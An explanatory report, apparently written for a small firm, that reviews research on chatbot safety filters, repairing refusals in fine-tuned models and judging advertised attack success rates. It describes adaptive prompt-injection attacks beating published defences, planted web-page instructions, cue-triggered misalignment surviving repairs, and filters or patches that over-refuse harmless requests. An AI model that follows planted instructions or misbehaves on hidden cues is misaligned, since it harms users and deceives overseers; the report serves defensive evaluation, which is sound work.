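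Some of the filters also blocked harmless requests too often. Wang and colleagues tried all 13 set-ups on 805 ordinary requests and on 1,000 harmless ones chosen because they look suspicious. The worst set-up on the ordinary requests wrongly blocked 8.3% of them, and a different set-up wrongly blocked 22.1% of the suspicious-looking ones. Their overall ranking is a poor guide to choosing a filter. Prompt Guard came first because the score gives speed and memory use as much weight as protection, although on average 60% of attacks got past it.

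#### New and unfamiliar prompts

A filter has more trouble classifying requests that differ from the examples it was trained on. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave LlamaGuard-8B 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts, and it blocked 72%. When they put the same requests into three unfamiliar forms, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%. The researchers were building a rival filter, and their test had no harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure false alarms. But even the 72% for plainly worded requests, the kind the filter was trained on, is well below the 95% accuracy that the researchers cite as reported for such products.

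Young found a similar fall using 1,445 prompts, 510 of them harmless. The best of the ten filters, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. It wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless prompts. The new prompts imitate ordinary professional questions, and some are hard to call harmful. One asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which an office manager might ask for good reason. The true gap may be smaller, but it would take many such prompts to explain the whole gap.

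A filter can block too much safe content in one test and miss too much harmful content in another, so a buyer who has read only one of the tests may expect the wrong kind of error. *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 filters, finds that Google's ShieldGemma models block large amounts of safe content and miss comparatively little harmful content. In Young's test, the larger ShieldGemma passed 96% of harmless prompts but caught only 32% of harmful ones.

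New threats also keep appearing after a filter is sold. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, report that engineers at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, used to need a few days to two weeks to update its filter for each new threat. An automated process cut that to 16–24 hours. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, but they also report, less flatteringly, that the company learned of missing categories of harm mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for help with gambling getting through. Pellow should ask any supplier how often it updates the filter and where to report a miss.

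#### The deployer's own rules

Pellow's main worries, such as advice on overriding a safety cut-out, may not appear in any standard list of harms. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters against rules drawn from the published policies of eight fields. Amazon's Bedrock filter caught 80% of violations in cybersecurity, 53% in finance and 33% in law. Microsoft's Azure filter caught none of the finance violations, probably because they lie outside the kinds of content it was built to detect. Assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the finance results also imply that Bedrock blocked about 12% of the harmless ones, though the researchers had deliberately made these similar to violations.

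Newer filters accept a deployer's own written rules, but models often fail to identify exactly which rules a conversation has broken. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations, each paired with policies of 16 to 33 rules on average. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, named exactly the broken rules in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, and in 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or conditions. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a filter designed for custom rules, scored 38.6% and 2.0% in the same two settings. Its score rose to 42.3% when it checked one rule at a time, with the relevant context already sorted.

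Pellow doesn't need an exact match, because the conversations broke about six rules each and a filter that found only one violation could still have blocked the reply. The scores also give little information about how often a filter would flag a harmless conversation. But the results do suggest that a filter's rules should be few and separate, without "unless", and that the filter should check them one by one.

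#### Other languages and long conversations

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reviews several benchmarks in which safeguards often weaken outside English. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Llama Guard, used as an input filter, let through 95% of 315 harmful prompts in Bengali. Even without a filter, the model gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of the 315 prompts, so here too most of the protection came from the model itself. A firm that changed models and relied on the filter to cover the difference could get more harmful answers than it expected.

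*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 existing filters in 13 settings that combined language with local rules. On harmful requests disguised as routine professional enquiries, Llama Guard 4 caught 16% and wrongly flagged 1% of similar harmless ones. A smaller version of GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught 72% and wrongly flagged almost none. On simpler requests it caught 94%, but its false alarms rose to 27%. GPT-OSS-Safeguard received the relevant rule with each request and Llama Guard did not, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of supplying the rule than for which filter is better. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels only 82% of the time, so small differences between filters may not be meaningful.

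Filters that check each message separately can miss a harmful aim spread over several turns. Filters that read the whole exchange help somewhat. Wang and colleagues tested 600 fixed prompts designed for such conversations and found that attacks succeeded 22.7% of the time without a filter, and between 10.7% and 22.3% of the time with three filters of this kind. Testers who adapted as they went succeeded far more often. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a separate monitor that tracks risk across a conversation and works alongside existing filters. Its developers measured false alarms on public chat records but not yet on real customers' conversations, so a small firm that used it would be among the first to learn how often it raises false alarms with real customers.

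### Less data and fewer powers

Every filter discussed so far is meant to recognise a bad request or a bad answer. Pellow can avoid much of that problem by limiting what the chatbot can access. The chatbot can now search the whole appointment book, including names and addresses. If the freelancer replaced that search with a function that returns only free time slots, no prompt could extract an address from the chatbot, because the model would never receive one. Customers who wanted to change a booking could use an ordinary web form, where conventional code would check their reference number and postcode the same way every time.

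Yang and colleagues describe a tightly restricted assistant once used by Linkt, an Australian toll-road service. It had fixed menus and fixed answers, so it could not make up an unsafe reply, but it also could not handle questions phrased in the customer's own words. Linkt's owner eventually built a replacement that uses a language model. A small firm could combine the two approaches by letting a model interpret the question and using approved text for the answers that matter most, such as what to do about a gas smell.

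None of this evidence measures how much harm such limits prevent. The case for them rests on their design, and it is strongest for private data and for actions such as refunds or cancellations, and weaker for advice. Pellow can remove the engineers' manuals from the chatbot's library and keep only the user handbooks, but the model may have learned from its training data how to override a cut-out, so instructions and filters are still needed for advice.

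### What speaks for each option

| Option | Cost | Added delay | Changing or removing it | Fit to the firm's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An afternoon of writing | Very little | Edit the text | Close, but nothing enforces it |
| Input filter | A setting or a fee, plus time spent on false alarms | Usually under half a second | Change a setting | Poor, unless it accepts custom rules |
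| Output filter | Much the same | Longer, as it must wait for the reply | Change a setting | As for input filters, but it can check the actual answer |
| Less data, fewer powers | A developer's time and some lost convenience | None | Rebuild the feature | Exact, within what the firm can list in advance |

A system prompt is easy to change, which helps when a new problem appears but also lets anyone with access weaken it without leaving much trace. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) collects claims from the research literature on both sides, including that anyone can reshape an assistant by editing plain text and that instructions about its persona are brittle. There is little direct evidence on how well instructions work. In a 50-sample comparison in *One Battle After Another* (2025), removing the system prompt hurt Gemini 3 Pro the most, while Llama 4 did about 2% better without it on one measure.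 The comparison tested general instruction following rather than safety, but it suggests that Pellow should recheck its system prompt whenever the platform changes the model.

Pellow should restrict the appointment book first, because that removes the most attractive target and produces no false alarms, and then add a few specific instructions on gas, safety devices and warranty terms. An input filter is worth adding if it costs little and the office can cope with its mistakes, especially if it can be limited to conversations where a mistake would be serious. A named person should be responsible for the filter's threshold and must count misses as well as complaints before changing it.

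## Choosing a repair for a fine-tuned model

If Pellow fine-tunes a model on its customer emails, it may need a weight repair as well as instructions and filters. Researchers have published many such repairs, and most restore refusals in their developers' own tests. But the results vary a good deal between models, and some repairs damage the skill the firm wanted from fine-tuning.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

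In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on only harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. One Llama model originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 ordinary instructions and answers, it began to offer a plan, but after the same amount of training on school maths problems, it still refused.

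The researchers then checked whether the fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier to separate the two using the original model's *activations*, the lists of numbers a model computes as it reads text, and applied it unchanged to every fine-tuned version. At the end of the user's request, the classifier worked about as well in all 138 versions as in the originals. In the versions with weakened refusals, the signal that a request was harmful had faded by the last position before the answer, where the classifier missed a median of 39% of harmful requests.

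This shows that the fading and the loss of refusals occur together, but not that one causes the other. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that harmless fine-tuning causes the loss of refusals by disrupting the pathway that turns such a signal into a refusal. That would also explain why small repairs can work, since they would only have to restore the pathway.

In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) found instead that fine-tuning blurs the separation between harmful and harmless requests in most of a model's layers, though the blurring was worse when the training data included more malicious examples. They measured how far apart the two groups were overall, while Cao and colleagues measured whether a fixed classifier could still separate them, so the two findings could both be true.

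In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the effect of fine-tuning on refusals depended heavily on the training data. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with helpful answers, weakened refusals in all seven main models. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, although the maths problems raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Pellow's emails are closer to Alpaca because they contain varied requests followed by obliging replies. But training on a narrow task can also make a model less safe. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to summarise everyday conversations, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 30.9%.

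Harmful compliance also depends partly on chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, harmful compliance differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. If Pellow retrains its model next year on much the same emails, this year's test result will be weak evidence about the new version. Testing only borderline requests would not be enough, because most of the harmful requests that the model complied with had not looked borderline in the original model.

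### Brief retraining on safety examples

The simplest repair is a little more fine-tuning, this time on harmful requests paired with refusals. It is often the only repair available to a firm that fine-tunes through a hosted service, because these services rarely let customers download or edit the weights.

For their one-example repair, Zhang and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests and used the original Llama 2 model to write a refusal to each. They then selected the single example that best met two aims. The repaired model should respond to harmful requests as the original model did, and to ordinary task requests as the fine-tuned model did. Leaving out a technical term, the selection minimises

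*D*(original, repaired) on harmful requests + *D*(fine-tuned, repaired) on task requests,

where *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two models' answers are. The chosen example asks how to bypass system security checks and gives a short refusal. The researchers trained the damaged model on it ten times over.

One refusal example can be enough to repair a model because different refusals push the weights in much the same direction. Zhang and colleagues compared the weight changes from single general refusals with the average change for the whole set. The overlap ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 means the main directions are identical.

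The choice of example still matters. After harmful training had raised a Llama 2 model's attack success rate to 95.2%, general refusals lowered it to 0.3% or less. A refusal about malware left it at 16.4%, and one about personal financial advice left it at 15.2%. A narrow example, such as one about boilers that Pellow might be tempted to write, could well repair less. Adding more safety examples gave little further protection and made the models worse at their tasks.

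The table gives the attack success rates for three models. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers and on harmless conversation summaries, and repaired it after each fine-tuning.

| Model | Original | After harmful training | Then repaired | After harmless summaries | Then repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
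| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

The harmful-training columns also matter to small firms. Few would deliberately train a model on harmful answers, but a firm that downloads a model someone else fine-tuned may not know what data was used.

#### What "full recovery" means

Zhang and colleagues write that one example fully recovers safety, meaning it returns the model to its original level of safety or slightly better. The selection formula uses the same target, because it rewards a repaired model for responding to harmful requests as the original did. Mistral's original level was poor, with harmful answers to about 78 of the 330 test requests before any fine-tuning. The repaired model still gave harmful answers to about 54. The repair worked as intended, but the model would still be a bad choice for a public chatbot.

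A Llama 3 model that the researchers fine-tuned on maths problems and did not repair had an attack success rate of 7.6%, less than half that of the repaired Mistral. For a firm that has not yet fine-tuned a model, the choice of original model may matter more than the choice of repair.

All the rates in the table come from static tests, so the zeros do not rule out failures on other requests or in an adaptive test.

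#### A second team's results

Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested the one-example repair in *TRACE*, a paper that presents a rival repair and is unrelated to the filter comparison of the same name. They fine-tuned the same Llama model and a newer Qwen model on 100, 500 or 1,000 harmful examples from three collections. After the repair, the Llama model answered harmful requests safely 100%, 67% and 13% of the time, and the Qwen model 36%, 53% and 2%. In Zhang and colleagues' own test with 1,000 harmful examples, the repaired Llama model gave no harmful answers.

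Several differences could explain the gap. Li and colleagues used different training data, requests and judge models. They also reused the published safety example instead of selecting a new one for each model, and they had an interest in showing their own method was better. But a small deployer would probably copy the published example too. The results are a good reason not to assume the repair will transfer, although they do not cover safety after purely harmless fine-tuning, the case closest to Pellow's.

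The second team did measure usefulness after harmless fine-tuning. In five of six combinations of model and task, the repair changed accuracy by about one point or less. In the sixth, it cut the Llama model's accuracy at writing database queries from 81% to 19%. Zhang and colleagues had found no loss on that task, but they scored how many words a query shared with the correct one, while Li and colleagues compared the structure of the two queries. A query with one wrong column name can score well on shared words and still fail the structural comparison. For Pellow, the equivalent error would be a warranty answer with the right wording and the wrong number of years.

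#### When more retraining hurts

Training on a larger set of safety examples can reduce a model's general ability. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six fine-tuning methods for restoring safety, testing the results on 1,900 unsafe questions. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, restored safety best in most cases. It also noticeably reduced Llama 3.1's general ability but had little effect on Gemma 2's.

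Most of the team's attempts to make Gemma 2 unsafe had failed. When the researchers applied the safety training anyway, three of the six methods made the model less safe. They also damaged and repaired Llama 3.1 five times. Its general ability declined modestly, and the repairs tended to become less effective with each round.

A firm should check whether fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals before repairing it. When the firm has new emails to add, it would probably do better to fine-tune the original model again than to put the already fine-tuned one through another round of training and repair.

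### Adding a safety direction

A second kind of repair needs no training, but it does need access to the weights. Someone runs the original model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and records the activations just before each answer would begin. The difference between the two averages gives a *safety direction*:

*v* = (*h* − *b*) / ‖*h* − *b*‖,

where *h* is the average activation on harmful prompts, *b* is the average on harmless prompts, and dividing by the length of the difference gives *v* a length of 1. The repair then changes selected tables of weights in the fine-tuned model. If *W* is one of those tables, the new table is

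*W* + λ*v*(*v*ᵀ*W*),

where λ sets the strength of the repair.

The repair multiplies the part of the layer's output along *v* by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if the output is (3, 4), the safety direction is (1, 0) and λ is 0.2, the repaired output is (3.6, 4). Real activations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. The repair can only strengthen a signal that is already present, which fits with Cao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning usually weakens the signal without erasing it.

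Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, package this repair as a small file that a deployer can attach to a model and remove. Computing the directions for a small model took one to two minutes on a single processor. The same file fits every model fine-tuned from the same original. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a similar repair that writes the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights.

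#### The audit of public models

Han and Takahashi tested the patch on models that other people had fine-tuned and published, which makes their evidence more realistic than most. The main study covered 14 small models from the Llama and Qwen families, two originals and twelve derivatives. It used 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks and grouped the results into four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is always better. The table shows scores for the original models and average scores for their derivatives before and after the version of the patch that the researchers feature most.

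| Score | Llama: original | Llama: fine-tuned | Llama: patched | Qwen: original | Qwen: fine-tuned | Qwen: patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Resistance to cyber misuse | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
| Acceptance of harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
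| Average of the four | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |

In the Llama group, fine-tuning lowered the safety score by 4.9 points on average and the patch raised it by 8.5, so the patched models ended up safer than the original. The average of all four scores fell by 4.2 points after fine-tuning, and the patch restored 2.3 of them, or about 55%, but it recovered none of the lost general ability. Han and Takahashi point out that the general score is a weak measure for such small models, since even the original scored only 16.9.

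The Qwen models had a different problem. They had become much more likely to refuse harmless requests, although their average safety had not fallen. The patch raised their safety further but made the over-refusal slightly worse. A deployer who assumed that every fine-tuned model needed a safety patch would have treated the wrong problem.

A stronger version of the patch, which applies a single direction throughout the model, made this trade-off severe. It raised the Qwen models' resistance to cyber misuse by 26.8 points but lowered their acceptance of harmless requests from 26.3 to 4.6. Many of the harmless prompts in that test look suspicious, so ordinary customers would be refused less often. Even so, a firm that measured only safety would probably have chosen this version, despite its refusing almost all the harmless requests in the test.

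#### Differences between individual models

The models also varied widely around these averages. One Llama derivative had lost 14.2 points of safety, while another had become 6.2 points safer than the original. The largest loss in the group, 17.5 points, was in the base Llama model, which its maker had not yet trained to follow instructions. Without that model, the average loss is about 3.1 points instead of 4.9.

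With the patch attached, one Llama derivative gained 6.5 points on the four-part average, but three of the eight got worse, by 1.1 to 2.0 points. To predict which models would benefit, Han and Takahashi measured how far each model's refusal direction had drifted from the original's. The drift did not predict the gain, so a deployer has to test its own model.

The results also depend on which harmless prompts are used for *b*. When the researchers replaced specialised test prompts with ordinary instructions, one of the three models that had got worse went from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.5. With the same change, a Qwen model's acceptance of harmless requests rose by 4.5 points instead of falling by 4.2, but its safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6.

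The benefits were smaller in larger models. Four derivatives of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 0.6 points on the four-part average. Four derivatives of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 0.4 points, because safety rose by 5.6 points but acceptance of harmless requests fell by 7.6.

All these figures depend on three judge models, which were unanimous on only 22.4% of the items they scored. Using one judge instead of the majority vote could turn an apparent safety gain into a loss. The direction-fitting prompts and the test prompts came from the same benchmarks but did not overlap. The researchers tested only fixed prompts and say they do not claim robustness to adaptive attacks or to attackers who have the model's weights.

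Han and Takahashi compared their patch with two other repairs on the Llama group. RESTA, which adds a much larger set of weight changes, produced the same 2.3-point average gain as the patch, but it improved safety less and caused less over-refusal. SafetyLock, which adjusts activations while the model runs, improved safety by 5.8 points but reduced the acceptance of harmless requests by 13.8 points, so the models scored lower on average than with no repair.

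#### Repairing while compressing

Firms that run their own model often compress it first, storing each weight with less precision to fit the model on cheaper hardware. Tan and colleagues build a repair into that step. They tune the compression to keep activations on harmless prompts close to their previous values and to move activations on harmful prompts away from theirs. This takes under 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card.

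When 5% of the training examples were malicious, the repair reduced the share of harmful answers from 40.4% to 7.9%. When 20% were malicious, the share fell from 51.0% to 11.0%. Task accuracy dropped by less than a point on average. The repair is attractive for a firm that has to compress its model anyway, but about one answer in ten is still harmful, which is a high rate.

Whether a small edit works also depends on how the model's makers trained it to refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three models. They wanted refusals that did not depend on a few fragile components, did not reduce the model's general ability and could be corrected by small edits. No method achieved all three, so a buyer should not assume that a model will be easy to patch.

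### Removing or resetting suspect weights

Other repairs are meant to undo only the harmful part of fine-tuning. A typical method uses a small calibration set of prompts to find the weights that contribute most to unsafe answers. It then either sets those weights to zero (*pruning*) or restores their values from before fine-tuning (*resetting*). If fine-tuning changed a weight from 0.50 to 0.62, pruning would make it 0 and resetting would make it 0.50. *Projection* is a gentler variant that removes only the part of a weight change that lies in a direction linked to unsafe behaviour.

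A repair that changes a model's weights can damage the skill that the firm paid for, because one weight can contribute both to that skill and to unsafe answers. Zhang and colleagues, who developed a competing repair, tried two such repairs on their Llama 2 model, whose attack success rate was 15.4% after training on database queries. Antidote, a pruning method, took about two minutes and reduced the rate to 10.8%, but lowered the score on the database task from 99.4 to 92.5. DirectionAlign, which resets weights, took about 80 minutes, reduced the rate to 2.1% and lowered the task score to 96.8.

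Li and colleagues found much larger losses in *TRACE* when the training data mixed a useful task with harmful examples. SafeDelta, a projection method, raised the share of safe answers from a Llama model from 12% to 98% but cut its accuracy on maths problems from 40% to 2%. SafeLoRA, another projection method, raised safe answers from 11% to 83% in a model trained to summarise conversations but lowered its summary score from 47 to 8. SafeDelta's repair would have looked nearly perfect to someone who ran only a safety test.

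The damage is hard to predict. On a Qwen model with the same mixture of maths and harmful examples, SafeDelta raised maths accuracy from 59% to 78%. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had weakened the model's earlier mathematical skill and that the repair restored part of it.

Their own method avoids most of these losses by preparing a patch in advance. They damage a copy of the original model in small steps of harmful training, and after each step they train the patch to restore refusals without reducing performance on ordinary tasks. The finished patch works on models with different amounts of damage. In twelve combinations of model and training data, at least 94% of answers to harmful requests were safe, and task accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of the unrepaired model's.

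The patch takes less than half a second to apply, but preparing it took about 21 minutes on data-centre hardware and required 5,000 harmful examples. The method therefore suits a company that hosts fine-tuning for many customers better than it suits Pellow. The evidence covers two models of eight to nine billion parameters and clearly harmful requests. Li and colleagues leave ambiguous requests, where over-refusal is most likely, to later work. Pellow could still ask its platform whether it applies any repair after fine-tuning, and how that repair affects ordinary answers.

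### Problems that stay hidden after a repair

A repaired model can pass a standard test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its earlier training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to write insecure code without warning the user. Such training can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model misbehaves in unrelated ways, such as giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers then fine-tuned one of these models, a version of GPT-4o, on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The misbehaviour almost disappeared on eight standard questions, but it was about ten times as common when an added instruction asked for the answers in a code-like format.

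Even after a tenfold increase, the rate with the added instruction was only 0.41%, or roughly ten answers in 2,400, and most of those came from two of the eight questions. The same pattern appeared with other models and other repair data, so it is probably not a fluke. On its own, though, it would be a weak reason to distrust a repair.

Their experiments with diluted data are more worrying. In one, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model misbehaved in fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions, but in 22.3% when the instruction resembled the code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes. The model gave no bad answers to the general questions, but 8.7% of its replies were bad when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

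An email archive could have the same structure. Suppose a former engineer at Pellow gave regular customers unsafe shortcuts, and those replies make up 5% of the archive. Testing the model with a general list of harmful requests might not reveal the problem, while a customer who writes as those regulars did might get the old advice. Nobody has tested this case, and the experiments used deliberately bad data. But Pellow can remove the engineer's replies before training with little effort, and include some held-out test cases written like the emails.

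Dubiński and colleagues did not test one-example repairs, safety directions or weight resets. Repairs that strengthen refusals may not help much with this problem, because a customer can get a dangerous answer to an innocent question, which gives the model no harmful request to refuse. The repairs the researchers did study reduced misbehaviour both with and without the cues, so they still consider them worth using, as long as developers do not treat passing a standard test as proof that the problem has gone.

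### Pellow's decision

Pellow may not need to fine-tune, because a system prompt with a few sample emails might get close enough to the tone of voice it wants. If that doesn't work and Pellow fine-tunes through a hosted service, brief retraining on a general refusal is the natural repair to try first. The service may set a minimum number of examples. Zhang and colleagues had to use ten for OpenAI's hosted GPT-4.1. Its attack success rate was 12.4% after harmless fine-tuning, and the repair reduced it to zero. If Pellow runs a downloaded model instead, a safety-direction patch has the advantage that the freelancer can detach it if it causes trouble.

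Whichever repair the freelancer tries, they should test the original, fine-tuned and repaired models on the same harmful requests and the same ordinary customer questions. The original's results show what the repair can reasonably restore, and comparing them with the fine-tuned model's results shows whether there was anything to repair. If the repaired model refuses more ordinary questions or gets more warranty answers wrong, the firm may be better off returning to the original and accepting a less familiar tone. If the original answers too many of the harmful requests, Pellow needs a different model.

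## Judging a reported attack success rate

Pellow's platform advertises that its filter stops 96% of harmful requests. The owner can't easily repeat the test behind that number, but can ask how the tester arrived at it. The answer matters because results depend heavily on the test. One defence, MetaSecAlign, had an attack success rate of 2% in its developers' static test and 96% in an adaptive one.

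### Twelve defences, tested again

The adaptive figure comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They retested twelve published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

The table shows seven of them. Each protected an AI agent that did office and travel tasks while reading material in which an attacker might have planted instructions. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the MetaSecAlign row, where it ran on a retrained Llama model. The researchers ran the static test themselves, so their figures can differ from those the developers first published.

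| Defence | Type | Static test | Adaptive test | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
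| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it switched on the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. A buyer who looked only at the attack results would choose a filter that makes the product much less useful.

The two attack columns also measure different things. The static test used one standard attack, while the adaptive tester had up to 800 tries at each aim and needed only one success. PromptGuard's 94% is therefore the share of aims at which the tester eventually succeeded, not the share of attempts that got through. Still, when the tester succeeded, the median number of tries was only between 13 and 46 in every row of the table.

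The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attempted 40 challenges for $20,000 in prizes. Together, they beat every challenge. The participants collectively succeeded in all 29 scenarios that the automated tester also attempted. The best individual succeeded in 75% of them and the automated tester in 69%.

### What to ask the supplier

Pellow's owner could put these questions in an email to the platform:

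- Which prompts did you use, and would answering them really cause harm?
- Had anyone used those prompts to build or tune the filter?
- Which model was behind the filter, and how did it do with the filter off?
- How many tries did each request get?
- Who or what decided whether a try had succeeded, and by what rule?
- Did you test the whole product or only the filter?

Lists of "harmful" prompts can contain many harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published list of 160 prompts, which various models had answered 31% to 52% of the time without a jailbreak. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were about political activity, and the researchers judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of them, might for seven and would not for two. Testing on a list like this makes a model look less safe than it is and gives too much credit to a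 filter that blocks every prompt.

Developers may also have trained a filter on the same prompts they test it on. Young's best filter, for example, did far worse on new prompts than on public ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that a defence that stops almost every attack in a public benchmark often gives way more easily than most when someone tries a new one.

A low attack success rate can be due entirely to the model behind the filter. When the October 2025 team repeated its static test with GPT-5 Mini, the attack success rate was 0% with every defence and with no defence. A supplier could have put any of those filters in front of that model and truthfully advertised a perfect score. The adaptive test did show differences between the defences, with a rate of 75% for both PromptGuard and no defence, 49% for PIGuard and 47% for Spotlighting.

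Judge models make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true failure rate of 50%. A judge that is right 80% of the time on both can still report 46% for one and 60% for the other, so a gap of that size between two suppliers may come entirely from the judge's errors.

A reported rate also depends on what counts as success. In a three-week competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security firm, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and also hid it from the user. The 464 participants succeeded in about 3% of more than 272,000 attempts, and presumably would have scored higher under a looser rule. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated attacks that changed an agent's answer from those that made it change stored data or take some other action. Against Claude Sonnet 5, adaptive attacks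 changed the answer 41% of the time and caused an action 8% of the time. Pellow would want both rates, because a wrong answer about a warranty is a different problem from an altered appointment.

Testing the filter alone can make a product look less safe than it is, because the model may refuse most of what the filter lets through, as happened when Wang and colleagues tested Llama Guard. It can also make the product look safer than it is. Chen and colleagues asked fifteen models to spot planted instructions on web pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, it had flagged that instruction in the spotting test.

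Pellow may not get many answers. In a mid-2026 comparison of what large developers publish about planted instructions, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed how success rates rise with repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score. A platform that resells these models may know even less. If nobody can say how the test worked, the owner should assume that it tried each prompt only once and that the filter's developers already knew the prompts.

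### One try or many

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. For the first, the testers drew 392 answers to each request and scored the most promising one, while for the second they scored a single answer. Much of the difference could come from the number of draws.

If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

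1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is just under 10% after ten tries and about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100. A 1% rate is fairly comforting if visitors try once or twice, but much less so if someone can leave a program trying overnight.

Real tries are rarely independent. Some aims are far easier than others, so successes cluster on the easy ones and extra tries add less than the formula predicts. But extra tries can add more than predicted when the tester learns from each refusal. The next table compares the formula with three sets of results. The Opus 5 figures come from Anthropic's July 2026 safety report on that model, and the Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The other two rows come from Chen and colleagues, whose testers started with an instruction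 found on a real website and revised it after each failure.

| Model | Success rate per try | Tries | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (coding tasks) | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (web pages) | 2.05% on the first try | 64 | 73% | 31% |
| Kimi K2 (web pages) | 0.59% on the first try | 64 | 32% | 95% |

Successful attacks can all cluster in a single scenario. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, about 15 of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded, all in the same one of the 14 scenarios. The formula would have predicted successes in about nine scenarios.

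The last two rows show that comparing products by their static rates can lead a buyer to choose the more vulnerable one. On the first try, Sonnet 5 looked more than three times as vulnerable as Kimi K2. Once the testers could adapt, Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the seven models in the study and Kimi K2 was the least.

The expected number of successes is the average success rate times the number of tries, whether or not the tries are independent. If 1% of tries succeed on average and Pellow's visitors make 30 tries a week between them, the firm should expect about 16 successes a year, even if no single visitor is persistent.

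### Later retests and the defences that held

Later studies also found higher rates in adaptive tests, but the size of the gap varies. In June 2026, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reported a retest of seven of the same twelve defences on two small models. For each defence, the researchers took the highest success rate any attack achieved. On one model, the average of these highest rates rose from 21.7% in static tests to 41.8% in adaptive ones. On the other, it rose by 11.5 points. These increases are much smaller than those reported in October 2025. An adaptive rate depends on the tester as well as the defence, so a supplier that reports one should also say who ran the test and with what resources.

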